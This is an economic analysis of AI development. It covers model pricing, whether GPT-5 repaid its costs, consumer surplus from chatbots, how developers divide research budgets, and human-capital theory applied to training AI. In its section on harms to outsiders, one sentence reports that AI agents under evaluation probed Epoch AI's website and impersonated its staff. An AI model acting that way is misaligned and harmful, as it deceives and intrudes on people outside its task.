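Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so a newer model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per task. That would make the cost per task fall more slowly than the price per token. The table shows the reverse, so something else must explain most of the disagreement. One cause is that Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale, while the faster estimates track the cheapest ways of reaching a given level of capability. Another is that the estimates cover different periods. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, whereas Epoch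 AI's estimate covers the years since 2023.

Even the prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell by much less than a factor of 5 a year. Zhu also calculated a price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But that result can't refute the 13-fold figure, because the calculation applies token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months and includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

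The newest capabilities seem to lose their price premium fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. Customers who always want the best model don't get this saving, because the cost of running leading models on the benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

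Developers rarely cut the price of a model after release, as the 7 per cent in the table's first row indicates. Almost all of the decline Zhu measured came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The owner of an older model therefore probably loses income mainly because customers leave.

### Payback on a single model

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a margin (revenue minus running costs) of $200 million in its first month. If the margin never changed, the model would repay its development cost in five months. If the margin shrinks by a constant percentage each month, the total it will ever earn is the first month's margin divided by that rate. At 15 per cent, the total is $200 million ÷ 0.15, or about $1.33 billion.

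| Monthly fall in margin | Total margin | Repays $1 billion in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | month 5 |
| 10% | $2 billion | month 7 |
| 15% | $1.33 billion | month 9 |
| 20% | $1 billion | never quite |
| 25% | $0.8 billion | never |

A decline of 15 per cent a month is about 7-fold a year, which is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for declines in the cost of a benchmark score. A decline of 25 per cent a month is about 32-fold a year, close to their figure for the highest band. But margins need not change at the same rate as prices. If a service sells for $10 and costs $7 to run, cutting the price by 15 per cent halves the margin. Growing sales and cheaper chips help offset this loss.

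The same calculation gives the value of a capability gain that keeps customers for longer. Slowing the monthly decline from 25 to 20 per cent adds $200 million to the model's total margin, and slowing it from 20 to 15 per cent adds another $333 million. A developer should pay no more for the gain than the margin it adds, unless it also helps with later models.

### Did GPT-5 repay its cost?

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have suggested that each model earns back its own cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next one. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) describes Amodei's example of a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. If the next model costs ten times as much, the company can spend $1 billion while earning $200 million and report a large loss, even though the first model brought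 in twice its training cost.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this claim on GPT-5, using press reports about OpenAI's finances. Of the $6 billion in revenue between August and December 2025, about $4 billion went to inference compute, including compute for free users, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries outside research, marketing and administration took nearly all of that. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and the gross profit didn't cover even that. At $0.5 billion a month, covering it would have taken ten months. GPT-5 was the main model only briefly, largely because of competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

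Even with the successor model GPT-5.2 included, the whole series had earned about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026, against development costs of more than $7 billion.

The choice of which research spending to count towards GPT-5 is somewhat arbitrary. Sevilla and colleagues left out work on earlier reasoning models that probably contributed to GPT-5, but they included research that will also help later models. The revenue figure covers everything OpenAI sold at the time, including older models, because the company doesn't report revenue by model. Amodei's example is also less favourable than it looks if the $200 million is revenue, because GPT-5's gross margin of about 30 per cent would leave $60 million to repay the $100 million cost.

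Margins seem to have risen since. Tunguz, an investor, quotes an analyst who puts Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. This would mean a gross margin of 70 to 80 per cent, but the revenue figure is second-hand and describes the best case. At a 70 per cent margin, GPT-5's revenue would have produced a gross profit of $4.2 billion, still a little less than the $5 billion.

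Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and that spending included unreleased models, which usually cost more than the models before them. The models then on sale had therefore probably covered their own compute, though this comparison leaves out salaries and other costs.

### What users gain

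The *private return* on a model is what its developer earns from it, and the *social return* also includes everyone else's gains and losses. Users gain when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it. Economists call the difference *consumer surplus*.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answers measure surplus directly because anyone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. From the share of users who accepted each sum, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. They put the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google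 and Microsoft at $14.2 billion in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson with a similar ratio of surplus to revenue: $97 billion in surplus for 2024 and about $7 billion in American revenue.

These estimates depend heavily on a minority of users. The median value was only $11.48 a month, and if every user had valued the tools at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12 per cent of users refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above that amount. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be keener on AI than most people.

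No single developer could collect this surplus by raising its prices. The survey question was about giving up every AI tool at once, but a customer who leaves ChatGPT can use Gemini or Claude instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which suggests many people would switch easily. They also cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

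### Can companies invest too much, or too little?

Part of what a developer earns from a better model comes from customers it takes from rivals. Economists call this *business stealing*. It raises the developer's private return but not the companies' joint income.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn a margin of $1 billion a year, and either can build a better model for $600 million. If only one builds it, that company takes $800 million of margin from its rival and has $1.2 billion left after paying for the model, while the rival has $200 million. If both build, they share the market as before and each has $400 million left. Each company is better off building whatever its rival does, because it ends up with $1.2 billion instead of $1 billion if the rival doesn't build, and $400 million instead of $200 million if the rival does. Yet both would have been better off if neither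 had built, because together they spent $1.2 billion without raising their combined margin.

Whether this race is wasteful for society depends on how much users gain from it. If the better models are worth an extra $2 billion to them beyond what they pay, the $1.2 billion was well spent. If the extra value is only $500 million, the companies have invested too much, even though each made a sensible choice.

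The race also changes how a company should value a capability gain. In the example, the second company to build earns no more than it did before, but it pays the $600 million because it would earn $800 million less by staying behind. A model like GPT-5 may be a reasonable investment even if it never earns back its development cost, provided that customers would otherwise have left for Gemini or Claude.

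Companies may also underinvest, for the opposite reason. Suppose a model costs $600 million and would be worth $5 billion to its users, but competition would let the developer keep only $400 million. No company would build it, although society would gain from it. Benefits that reach others are called *spillovers*. Rivals receive some of them too, when they copy published methods or train on a leading model's outputs. The sooner an open model catches up, the less of a gain the leading developer can keep.

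Harm to outsiders makes overinvestment more likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded possible harms such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise from their estimate. Other harms fall on people who are not customers. According to Epoch AI, another organisation was evaluating AI agents in October 2026 when the agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they obtained no private data.

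The $172 billion is the value of having AI chatbots at all, so it can't show whether the latest round of spending was worthwhile. The change between surveys is more relevant. From July 2025 to March 2026, the average monthly value per user rose by $26.50, or about $31 billion a year for the original 99 million users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Its rivals also had large budgets. Some of the rise may come from habit rather than better models, but the figure also leaves out businesses and every other country. Gains to users this large make it unlikely that most of the spending merely moved customers between companies, unless the harm to outsiders is also large.

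## How does a better model change where the next dollar should go?

Each developer has to divide its budget between training runs, experiments, data, staff and AI models that help with research. The standard rule in economics is to divide it so that the last dollar spent on each yields the same benefit. If another $1 million of data would improve the next model more than another $1 million of experiments, the developer should move money from experiments to data. Because returns diminish, each dollar moved narrows the gap, and the developer should stop when the gap closes.

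A better model upsets this balance because it can write code, generate training data and check answers, which changes the return on the last dollar spent in several uses at once.

### From spending shares to elasticities

Outsiders can rarely observe marginal returns, but they can sometimes observe spending, and the rule links the two. Suppose research output is

researchers^0.4 × compute^0.6

and a company has $100 million to spend at fixed prices. If it splits the money evenly, another $1 million for researchers buys 2 per cent more of that input and raises output by about 0.8 per cent. Another $1 million for compute raises output by about 1.2 per cent. The company does better by moving money to compute until it spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on compute, where another $1 million adds about 1 per cent in either use. The spending shares, 40 and 60 per cent, then equal the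 elasticities, 0.4 and 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. Let X be the quantity of an input, p its price and R research output. When a company produces a given output as cheaply as possible, every input satisfies

p = μ × marginal return of X

where μ is the cost of one more unit of output. It must be the same for all inputs, or the company could save money by swapping one for another. Multiplying both sides by X turns the left side into spending on that input. The elasticity is the marginal return times X ÷ R, so

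spending on X = μ × R × elasticity of X

Since μ × R is the same for every input, spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity. If returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output, the elasticities add up to 1, so each input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

The result fails when a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". In that position, another dollar of chips would add more than another dollar of anything else, so compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. The same happens with researchers if hiring one more means raising everyone's pay.

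Managers can also misjudge returns, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares still reflect what the company believes about marginal returns. The shares only describe small changes, so a company can't use an elasticity of 0.6 to predict what would happen if it bought ten times as many chips for the same staff.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) compared the capital intensity of deep learning with that of American academic research in science and engineering. For the academic research, they inferred the elasticity of capital from its share of spending, about 6 per cent in 2020. For deep learning, they worked in the other direction, starting from elasticities estimated using computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They concluded that a competitive research business using deep learning would be about five times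 as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. Later figures for language models also suggest heavy spending on equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

### How developers divide the money

The estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending went to final training runs depends only slightly on an accounting assumption. Journalists had reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. If it were three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8 per cent.

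The two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, had far smaller budgets. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over a year, 12.3 per cent of it on final runs, and that MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6 per cent of it on final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 per cent, but this is too low because the total still includes research on them.

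MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the leading AI companies, both spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI argues from this that copying methods others have already tested isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. Copying might still be expected to let companies behind the leaders spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't.

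Final runs can be good value even though they get a small share of spending. If OpenAI divided its money well, the last dollar spent on a final run was worth as much as the last dollar spent on an experiment. One reason to spend so much on experiments is that their results can improve several later models, while a final run produces weights that may lose most of their commercial value within a year.

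Developers also have to divide compute between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That share was about 66 per cent, up from about 51 per cent a year earlier. Over the same six months, serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion of revenue, or almost $7 for each dollar spent serving them.

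Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so putting chips into research probably meant giving up sales. This suggests that the company valued the last dollar of research compute very highly. But the $7 is an average, and the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this would accept a large loss of current sales.

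### Does a stronger model gain more from further training?

Starting capability seems to make little difference to the gains from training as a whole. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whether the model is weak or strong.

In reinforcement learning, starting capability does matter, because many methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is

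1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

| Chance of solving the problem once | Chance of a mixed result in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

If better pre-training raises a model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the model becomes about 50 times as likely to learn something from that problem. The same improvement makes easy problems nearly useless for training. A stronger starting model therefore gains more from further training only if the developer also has harder problems for it, so better pre-training raises the return on writing them.

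The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning has separate values for starting performance and the ceiling, and better pre-training can raise both. In the earlier example, the model started at 30 per cent and had a ceiling of 61 per cent, so reinforcement learning could add 31 points. If better pre-training raises the start to 50 and the ceiling to 71, reinforcement learning can add only 21 points, though the final model is better. If the ceiling rises to 90 instead, it can add 40.

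A larger model also costs more to train with reinforcement learning. With ten times as many active parameters, each attempt of the same length takes about ten times the compute, so a larger model can learn more per attempt and still gain less per dollar. To choose between more pre-training and more reinforcement learning, a developer needs starting pass rates, ceilings and costs for several model sizes, not just final scores.

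### When models write and check the data

How better models affect the value of human data depends on who can check the result. Suppose an expert charges $100 to write a training example. A model can draft one for $1, the expert charges $20 to check it, and half the drafts are good. A good example now costs ($1 + $20) ÷ 0.5, or $42, of which the expert receives $40. The developer will spend more on experts than before only if it buys more than 2.5 times as many examples.

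If a program can do the checking, as it can for many coding and mathematics problems, the developer no longer needs the expert, and a good example costs little more than $2. Human examples of this kind then lose most of their value to the developer. People may still be needed to design the practice tasks and decide what counts as success, though Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with the design too.

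Models can also check each other's work, but this is least reliable where new data would be most useful. Suppose a checking model accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half the answers it checks are correct, about 90 per cent of those it accepts are correct. On problems so hard that only 5 per cent of answers are correct, two-thirds of those it accepts are wrong. An expert who can tell correct answers from wrong ones is worth far more on these problems, so better models can reduce the value of routine human data while raising the value of expert judgement on problems at the limit of the models' ability.

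Cunningham and colleagues consider better filtering of pre-training text a one-time gain, because a developer can remove the same bad text only once. They expect the supply of post-training data to respond more to spending, and expect that more of its production can be automated. That would favour spending the next dollar on new practice tasks rather than further filtering. There are few public estimates of what developers spend on either.

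### Is one more engineer worth more or less?

Two kinds of AI help that raise a team's output by the same amount can have opposite effects on the value of another engineer. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. With 100 engineers and 100 units of compute, output is 100, and one more engineer adds about 0.5.

If AI makes each of 100 engineers four times as productive, they do the work of 400 and output doubles from 100 to 200. One more engineer then does the work of four and adds about 1.0. If AI agents instead do the work of 300 additional engineers but make nobody faster, output also doubles to 200, but one more engineer adds only about 0.25 because more workers share the same compute.

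| | Output | Added by one more engineer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.5 |
| AI makes engineers four times as productive | 200 | 1.0 |
| AI does the work of 300 more engineers | 200 | 0.25 |

The first case is more likely while AI can do only part of a job. If a project takes 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of choosing experiments and interpreting results, an AI model that takes over the coding lets an engineer finish 2.5 projects in the time that one used to take. The engineer becomes more valuable as long as there are worthwhile projects and enough compute to run them. Once AI can also do the other 40 hours of work, a developer should pay no more for another engineer than it would cost to have AI do the same work.

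Developers kept hiring quickly while their models improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. These figures include sales and other non-research staff, so they are only weak evidence that another researcher was still worth the salary.

Some research work still seems to need people. OpenAI's July announcement of a family of models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that the flagship, Sol, scored 68.3 per cent on an internal test of debugging research systems, up from 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. An engineer who can fix the remaining failures may become more valuable as AI handles the rest, but a further rise in the score would leave that engineer less to do. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to compare the returns to spending on AI agents, on people and on teams that combine them. Developers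 would have to repeat the comparison with each new model.

### Better models or more copies?

A developer that wants more AI work done can train a better model or run more copies of the one it has. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied this exchange for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models made long answers common. Cunningham and colleagues use their results in a formula for AI's contribution to research:

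effective AI researchers = K × C^γ

K is inference compute, C is capability (the exponential of the ECI), and γ measures how much quality counts relative to quantity. The derived value of γ is about 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. A tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 ECI points, which is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by between 9 and 90.

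In the earlier formula, output ∝ I × T^c, the exponent c equals 6.5 × γ, because capability rises by 6.5 points per natural-log unit of training compute. The range for γ therefore gives a c of about 1 to 2, compared with Epoch AI's figure of around 1. If a FLOP costs the same for training as for running the model, the equal-return rule gives T = c × I. A developer should then use about as much compute for training as for running the model if c is 1, and twice as much for training if c is 2.

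The estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations, and Cunningham and colleagues call it out of date. It also depends on the disputed slope of 6.5. With a slope of 5, the same trade-off between training and inference would imply a γ of 0.2 to 0.4.

Newer results suggest that no single γ fits every task. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn real software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports scores of 15.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with a two-hour limit. Tripling Sol's limit to six hours raised its score to 33.7 per cent, almost as large a gain as the one from switching models. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can demonstrate flaws in complex software, the new model raised the score from 45.8 to 71.2 per cent, while running four agents in parallel added only another 3 points. OpenAI doesn't say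 how much more training compute the new model used, so these results show how a better model compares with more inference, but not how much extra training it took.

A cheaper model is sometimes a better buy for research than the most capable one. OpenAI charges half as much per token for GPT-5.6 Terra as for Sol, yet Terra scored higher on two of four internal tests of AI research skills. Terra scored 14.5 per cent to Sol's 9.7 on a test based on NanoGPT, a small language model, and 51.5 per cent to Sol's 50.3 on PostTrainBench Lite. For such work, the next dollar might buy more if spent on extra copies of Terra.

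The exchange also has limits. *GATE* separates the number of tasks that AI can do from the amount of AI labour available for each. More copies of a model help with a new kind of task only if repeated attempts sometimes succeed and someone can recognise the success.

### OpenAI's shift towards coding inference

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Coding inference means running AI models to write and test code for its own staff. OpenAI's total compute was also growing. According to Epoch AI, the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research compute grew at that rate, it rose about 1.7-fold in six months, and the compute used for coding inference rose about 170-fold.

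OpenAI didn't publish the share itself. It must have been 1 per cent or less at the start, since it can't exceed 100 per cent now. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would change the budget only slightly, while a rise from 0.3 to 30 per cent would transform it. Cunningham and colleagues think inference probably still takes a small share of research spending compared with staff and experiments.

If the share is treated as an elasticity, OpenAI came to expect 1 per cent more coding inference to increase research by about 100 times as large a percentage as before. Cheaper inference alone would not necessarily raise the share. In the formula researchers^0.4 × compute^0.6, a company that finds compute at half the price buys twice as much and still spends 60 per cent of its budget on it. The share rises only if AI work replaces other inputs or better models become useful for tasks at which earlier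 ones failed.

OpenAI may also have started with too little coding inference, in which case the share going to it could have risen 100-fold even if the optimal share never changed. Staff might use AI heavily because they aren't charged for it. But during internal testing of GPT-5.6, average daily output tokens per active researcher were more than double the highest level seen with GPT-5.5. Such a quick change suggests that the new model caused the increase, although a model that writes more for the same task would also raise the token count. OpenAI cautions that such figures don't measure research progress.

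Some spending on inference for coding pays for itself quickly. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol independently completed several improvements to inference efficiency. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in six months, so providing the same service for 1 per cent less would have saved it about $24 million. When customers want more than a company can serve, the freed chips can be worth more than the savings.

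The shift also changes how much the next model improvement is worth to its developer. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, one more ECI point raises research effort by approximately γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to inference. If S is 1 per cent, research effort rises by 0.15 to 0.3 per cent. For a company with a $10 billion research budget, that is worth about as much as another $15 million to $30 million of research spending. If S is 10 per cent, the same ECI point is worth $150 million to $300 million.

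## Does the economics of human learning fit the training of AI?

Economists call a person's skill *human capital* because people build it by investing and then earn from it. Skill also helps people gain more skill. Someone who has learned algebra can earn more and learn calculus faster. A better AI model likewise brings in more revenue and helps its developer build the next one. But people usually have to give up working time to learn, and much of the theory of human capital follows from that.

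### What training costs a worker

The cost of training includes everything that could otherwise have gone into current output. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker 1994, first published in 1962) counts the trainee's time and effort, other people's teaching, and equipment and materials. The trainee's time is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. Its cost is what the trainee would have produced by working, which economists call *forgone earnings*.

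Suppose a trainee could produce $40,000 of work in a year but spends half the year learning, and the teaching and materials cost $10,000. The training costs $30,000, two-thirds of it in lost output. Who pays depends on who can use the skill. If other employers value it just as much, the worker can leave for one of them as soon as the training ends, so the current employer cannot recover the cost. The worker has to pay by accepting a wage of $10,000 for the year. If the skill is useful only to the current employer, both sides lose when the worker leaves, and Becker expects them to share the cost. If they split it equally, the wage is $25,000.

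The American armed forces did not follow this logic. They paid for training that was useful elsewhere and then offered skilled staff less than civilian employers did. Becker reports that well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

Training is worthwhile if the later gains, discounted to today's money, at least cover the cost. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a gain of $105 in a year is worth $100 now.

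### Ben-Porath's model of learning over a lifetime

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, asked how much a person should invest in learning at each age. In his model, skill changes over a year by

change in H = θ × (s × H)^a × M^b − δ × H

H is the person's skill, s is the share of working time spent learning, and M is purchased inputs such as tuition and books. θ is the ability to learn, and δ is the rate at which skill deteriorates. The exponents a and b sum to less than 1, so someone who doubles both learning time and purchases in one year gains less than twice as much skill. This gives people a reason to spread their learning over many years. Without it, they would study full-time until a certain date and then stop.

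A year's learning costs

w × s × H + spending on M

where w is what one unit of skill earns in a year. The first part is forgone earnings.

Skill speeds up learning but also raises the pay a worker gives up for each hour spent learning. A worker who earns $30 an hour and needs 10 hours to learn a new technique loses $300 in pay. With twice the skill, the same worker would earn $60 an hour but need only 5 hours, so the loss would still be $300. Ben-Porath's *neutrality* assumption is that skill always raises the productivity of learning and the hourly pay given up in the same proportion.

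The lecture notes by García and Heckman (2023), *Human Capital Accumulation and Earnings Dynamics over the Life Cycle*, show the cancellation in the condition for the best choice of learning time. A person should keep adding time until the earnings lost equal the value of the skill gained:

w × H = V × H × (skill gained from one more unit of s × H)

V is the value today of one more unit of skill. The person's current skill, H, multiplies both sides and cancels. Someone with twice the skill therefore spends half as much time learning, gives up the same earnings and gains the same amount of skill.

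With skill out of the way, only V can change the amount of investment as a person gets older. Ben-Porath derives it by adding up the discounted earnings from one unit of skill until retirement:

V = w ÷ (i + δ) × (1 − e^(−(i + δ) × years to retirement))

where i is the interest rate. The table assumes an interest rate of 5 per cent, deterioration of 3 per cent a year and retirement at 65. Its last column is for a person whose learning takes only time, with a equal to 0.5, in which case forgone earnings are proportional to V².

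| Age | Value of skill that earns $1 a year | Investment compared with age 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $11.99 | 100% |
| 45 | $9.98 | 69% |
| 55 | $6.88 | 33% |
| 60 | $4.12 | 12% |
| 64 | $0.96 | 1% |

The 60-year-old in this model learns as well as the 25-year-old. Investment falls because new skill has fewer years left in which to earn.

Very young people have so little skill that even full-time study gives them less learning than they would like, so they earn nothing at first. Later their earnings rise, both because they have more skill and because they spend less time adding to it.

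### How well does the model describe people?

Ben-Porath warned that the convenience of assuming neutrality was no substitute for relevance. His 1967 paper also gives a version in which time and skill have separate exponents. If skill helps people work more than it helps them learn, the worker in the example might need 8 hours at $60, or $480, to learn the technique, and would have another reason to invest less over time. If skill helps them learn more than it helps them work, the technique might take 4 hours and cost $240. Investment could then rise for a while before the approach of retirement reduced it.

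In *The Production of Human Capital over Time*, Ben-Porath (1970) tested neutrality against the economist Jacob Mincer's estimates of what American men invested in on-the-job training in 1958. If neutrality holds, investment declines with age, and the rate of decline rises each year by roughly the interest rate. The implied interest rates were in the high twenties for men with elementary schooling, the low twenties for high school graduates and the high teens for college graduates, all higher than Mincer's rates of return of 19.3, 15.1 and 11.5 per cent. The decline also sped up sharply after men reached their mid-thirties, which the model doesn't predict. Ben-Porath tentatively rejected neutrality, but the test was weak because Mincer had inferred investment from earnings rather than observing it.

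A newer and more basic criticism is that economists can't be confident of the exponents in the standard Ben-Porath model even for people. *The Human Capital Production Function* (Gao, Keane and colleagues, 2026) found that the model is "weakly identified": quite different combinations of its parameters fit the data almost equally well. There are therefore no reliable human numbers to carry over to AI. Any forecast made with the model would depend on those numbers, although the model's logic doesn't.

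Gao and colleagues estimated a different model, in which people build skill by working. Keane explains in *Income Taxation in a Life Cycle Model with Human Capital* that a worker who takes an hour off in this kind of model loses both the wage and the experience the hour would have brought.

### Skill that raises the return to later learning

Another branch of the theory deals with the order in which people acquire skills. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, used two properties to explain why early childhood matters so much. One is *self-productivity*, which means that skill at one stage leads to more skill at the next. The other is *dynamic complementarity*, which means that earlier investment raises the return to later investment. Complementarity also implies that early investment isn't productive if nobody follows it up, as Cunha, Heckman and Lochner (2006)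 point out in *Interpreting the Evidence on Life Cycle Skill Formation*.

Suppose a child's final skill is the square root of the product of early and later investment. If early investment is 4, raising later investment from 4 to 16 raises skill from 4 to 8. If early investment is 16, the same increase raises skill from 8 to 16, which is twice the gain. If later investment is zero, skill is zero no matter how large the early investment was.

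VoxChina's *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* distinguishes this from *static* complementarity, in which a person's current skill makes current learning more productive. For an early investment to help learning years later, the skill it produced also has to last until then.

The evidence on whether existing skill raises the return to learning in people is mixed. *Dynamic Complementarity* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that it does, from a programme of home visits to families in rural China. *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation* (Agostinelli and Wiswall) found that parents' investments in American children aged 5 and 6 were substantially more productive for those with lower existing skills. Existing skill may not always raise the return to training for AI models either.

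Complementarity also doesn't necessarily lead skilled people to invest more in learning. In Ben-Porath's model, skill makes each hour of study more productive, but it also raises the earnings given up during that hour. If skill didn't raise those forgone earnings, people would invest more as they became more skilled.

### A worker and an AI model as learners

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, treats humans and AI as learning systems of the same kind. Both follow a curve with diminishing returns:

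human skill = ceiling × (1 − e^(−g × study))

AI skill = ceiling × (1 − e^(−g × data × compute))

Humans and AI can differ in both the constant g, which sets the speed of learning, and the ceiling, which is the highest possible skill. If g × data × compute is 1, an AI model has reached 63 per cent of its ceiling. Doubling the compute raises this to 86 per cent, and doubling it again raises it to 98 per cent.

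These curves flatten much sooner than the measured ones. Starting from 63 per cent, ten times the compute would remove almost all of the remaining gap, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it removes only about 30 per cent of the avoidable loss. Wong presents the formula behind these curves as motivated by scaling laws, not as a literal version of them.

In Wong's model, people divide a lifetime of learning, which the paper calls a Ben-Porath budget, between two kinds of skill. One kind can be learned from records such as text. The other comes from personal experience, such as a doctor's experience of breaking bad news to many patients. AI has no such budget, because its data are fixed and its skill rises as compute gets cheaper. Wong concludes that some tasks will remain human however cheap compute becomes, but this follows from assuming that AI has no experience-based skill at all and that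 some tasks require it.

The paper is about what people should learn, so it doesn't cover how much a developer should spend on training. Learning also doesn't reduce anyone's working time in the paper, so neutrality plays no role. Only the first comparison in the table below comes from Wong. The other comparisons and the chip calculations that follow are original analysis, and no published study supports them.

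| Part of the theory | Worker | AI model | Comparison from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Study | Data and compute | Wong |
| Purchased inputs | Tuition and books | Chips, data and researchers' work | Original analysis |
| Forgone earnings | Hours not worked | Customers not served | Original analysis |
| Depreciation | Fading skill | Obsolescence | Original analysis |
| End of earnings | Retirement | Replacement | Original analysis |
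| Owner of the skill | The worker | The developer | Original analysis |

Unlike a skilled person, a trained model can be copied, so the same improvement raises the value of every copy's work. If training adds $1 to the value of each hour's work, a person who works 2,000 hours a year gains $2,000 a year. A developer that runs 100,000 copies of a model around the clock gains $876 million a year, provided that the price of the work doesn't fall.

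That proviso matters more for AI than for people. Ben-Porath assumes that each person has only a tiny share of the economy's skill, so one person's learning doesn't affect what skill earns. A large developer can't assume this, so w in the formula for V depends on how much the developer sells.

A model can keep answering customers while its developer trains the successor. In the simplest case, training therefore involves no forgone earnings, and its only costs are chips, data and salaries. Neutrality then fails, because a more capable model may make further training more productive without making it more expensive.

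Self-productivity also works differently in AI. A child's new skills build on existing ones, but developers usually start pre-training with random weights, so the new model inherits nothing directly from the old one. The old model helps by writing code, generating training data and checking answers. Post-training is more like human learning because it builds on a model that has already learned something. A stronger starting model can gain more from post-training if the developer has problems of the right difficulty.

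The pace of learning matters less for an AI model than for a person. In Ben-Porath's formula, learning the same amount in one year instead of two costs a person more. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss depends on the size of the model and the total amount of data, not on how many months the training takes. Returns to AI training diminish as total compute grows, even if the developer spreads the training over a longer period.

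Becker points out that a worker owns a skill automatically, because nobody can use it without the worker's consent, while companies that do research need patents or secrecy to stop rivals from using the results. In this respect, an AI model is more like research. Rivals can copy published methods or train on the model's outputs, and someone who stole the weights could run the model. But the developer avoids a risk that employers take when they pay for general training, which is that the trained worker will resign or ask for a higher wage.

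The theory still applies in its original form to the developer's staff. Researchers who learn how to train large models own that skill and can take it to another company.

AI models don't retire, but developers do replace them, and further training of a model becomes less worthwhile as its replacement approaches, just as training a worker does near retirement. The developer, however, can keep operating indefinitely. In Ben-Porath's model, a person who never retired would keep investing at a constant rate, so there is no reason to expect a developer to invest less merely because it has been training models for many years.

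### When training takes chips from customers

A developer whose chips are all busy faces something like the worker's choice between studying and earning. It can't sell a chip-hour that it uses for training. The cost of that hour is what customers would have paid for it, minus any other costs of serving them. This may be more than the developer pays for the chip-hour itself.

To see what difference this makes, suppose that training raises capability by

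gain = √(chip-hours × current capability)

with chip-hours counted in millions. This has the same form as the learning part of Ben-Porath's formula, with an exponent of 0.5 and chip-hours in place of time. Suppose too that each unit of capability gained is worth $4 million to the developer. The current model has a capability of 100, and a chip-hour costs $2.

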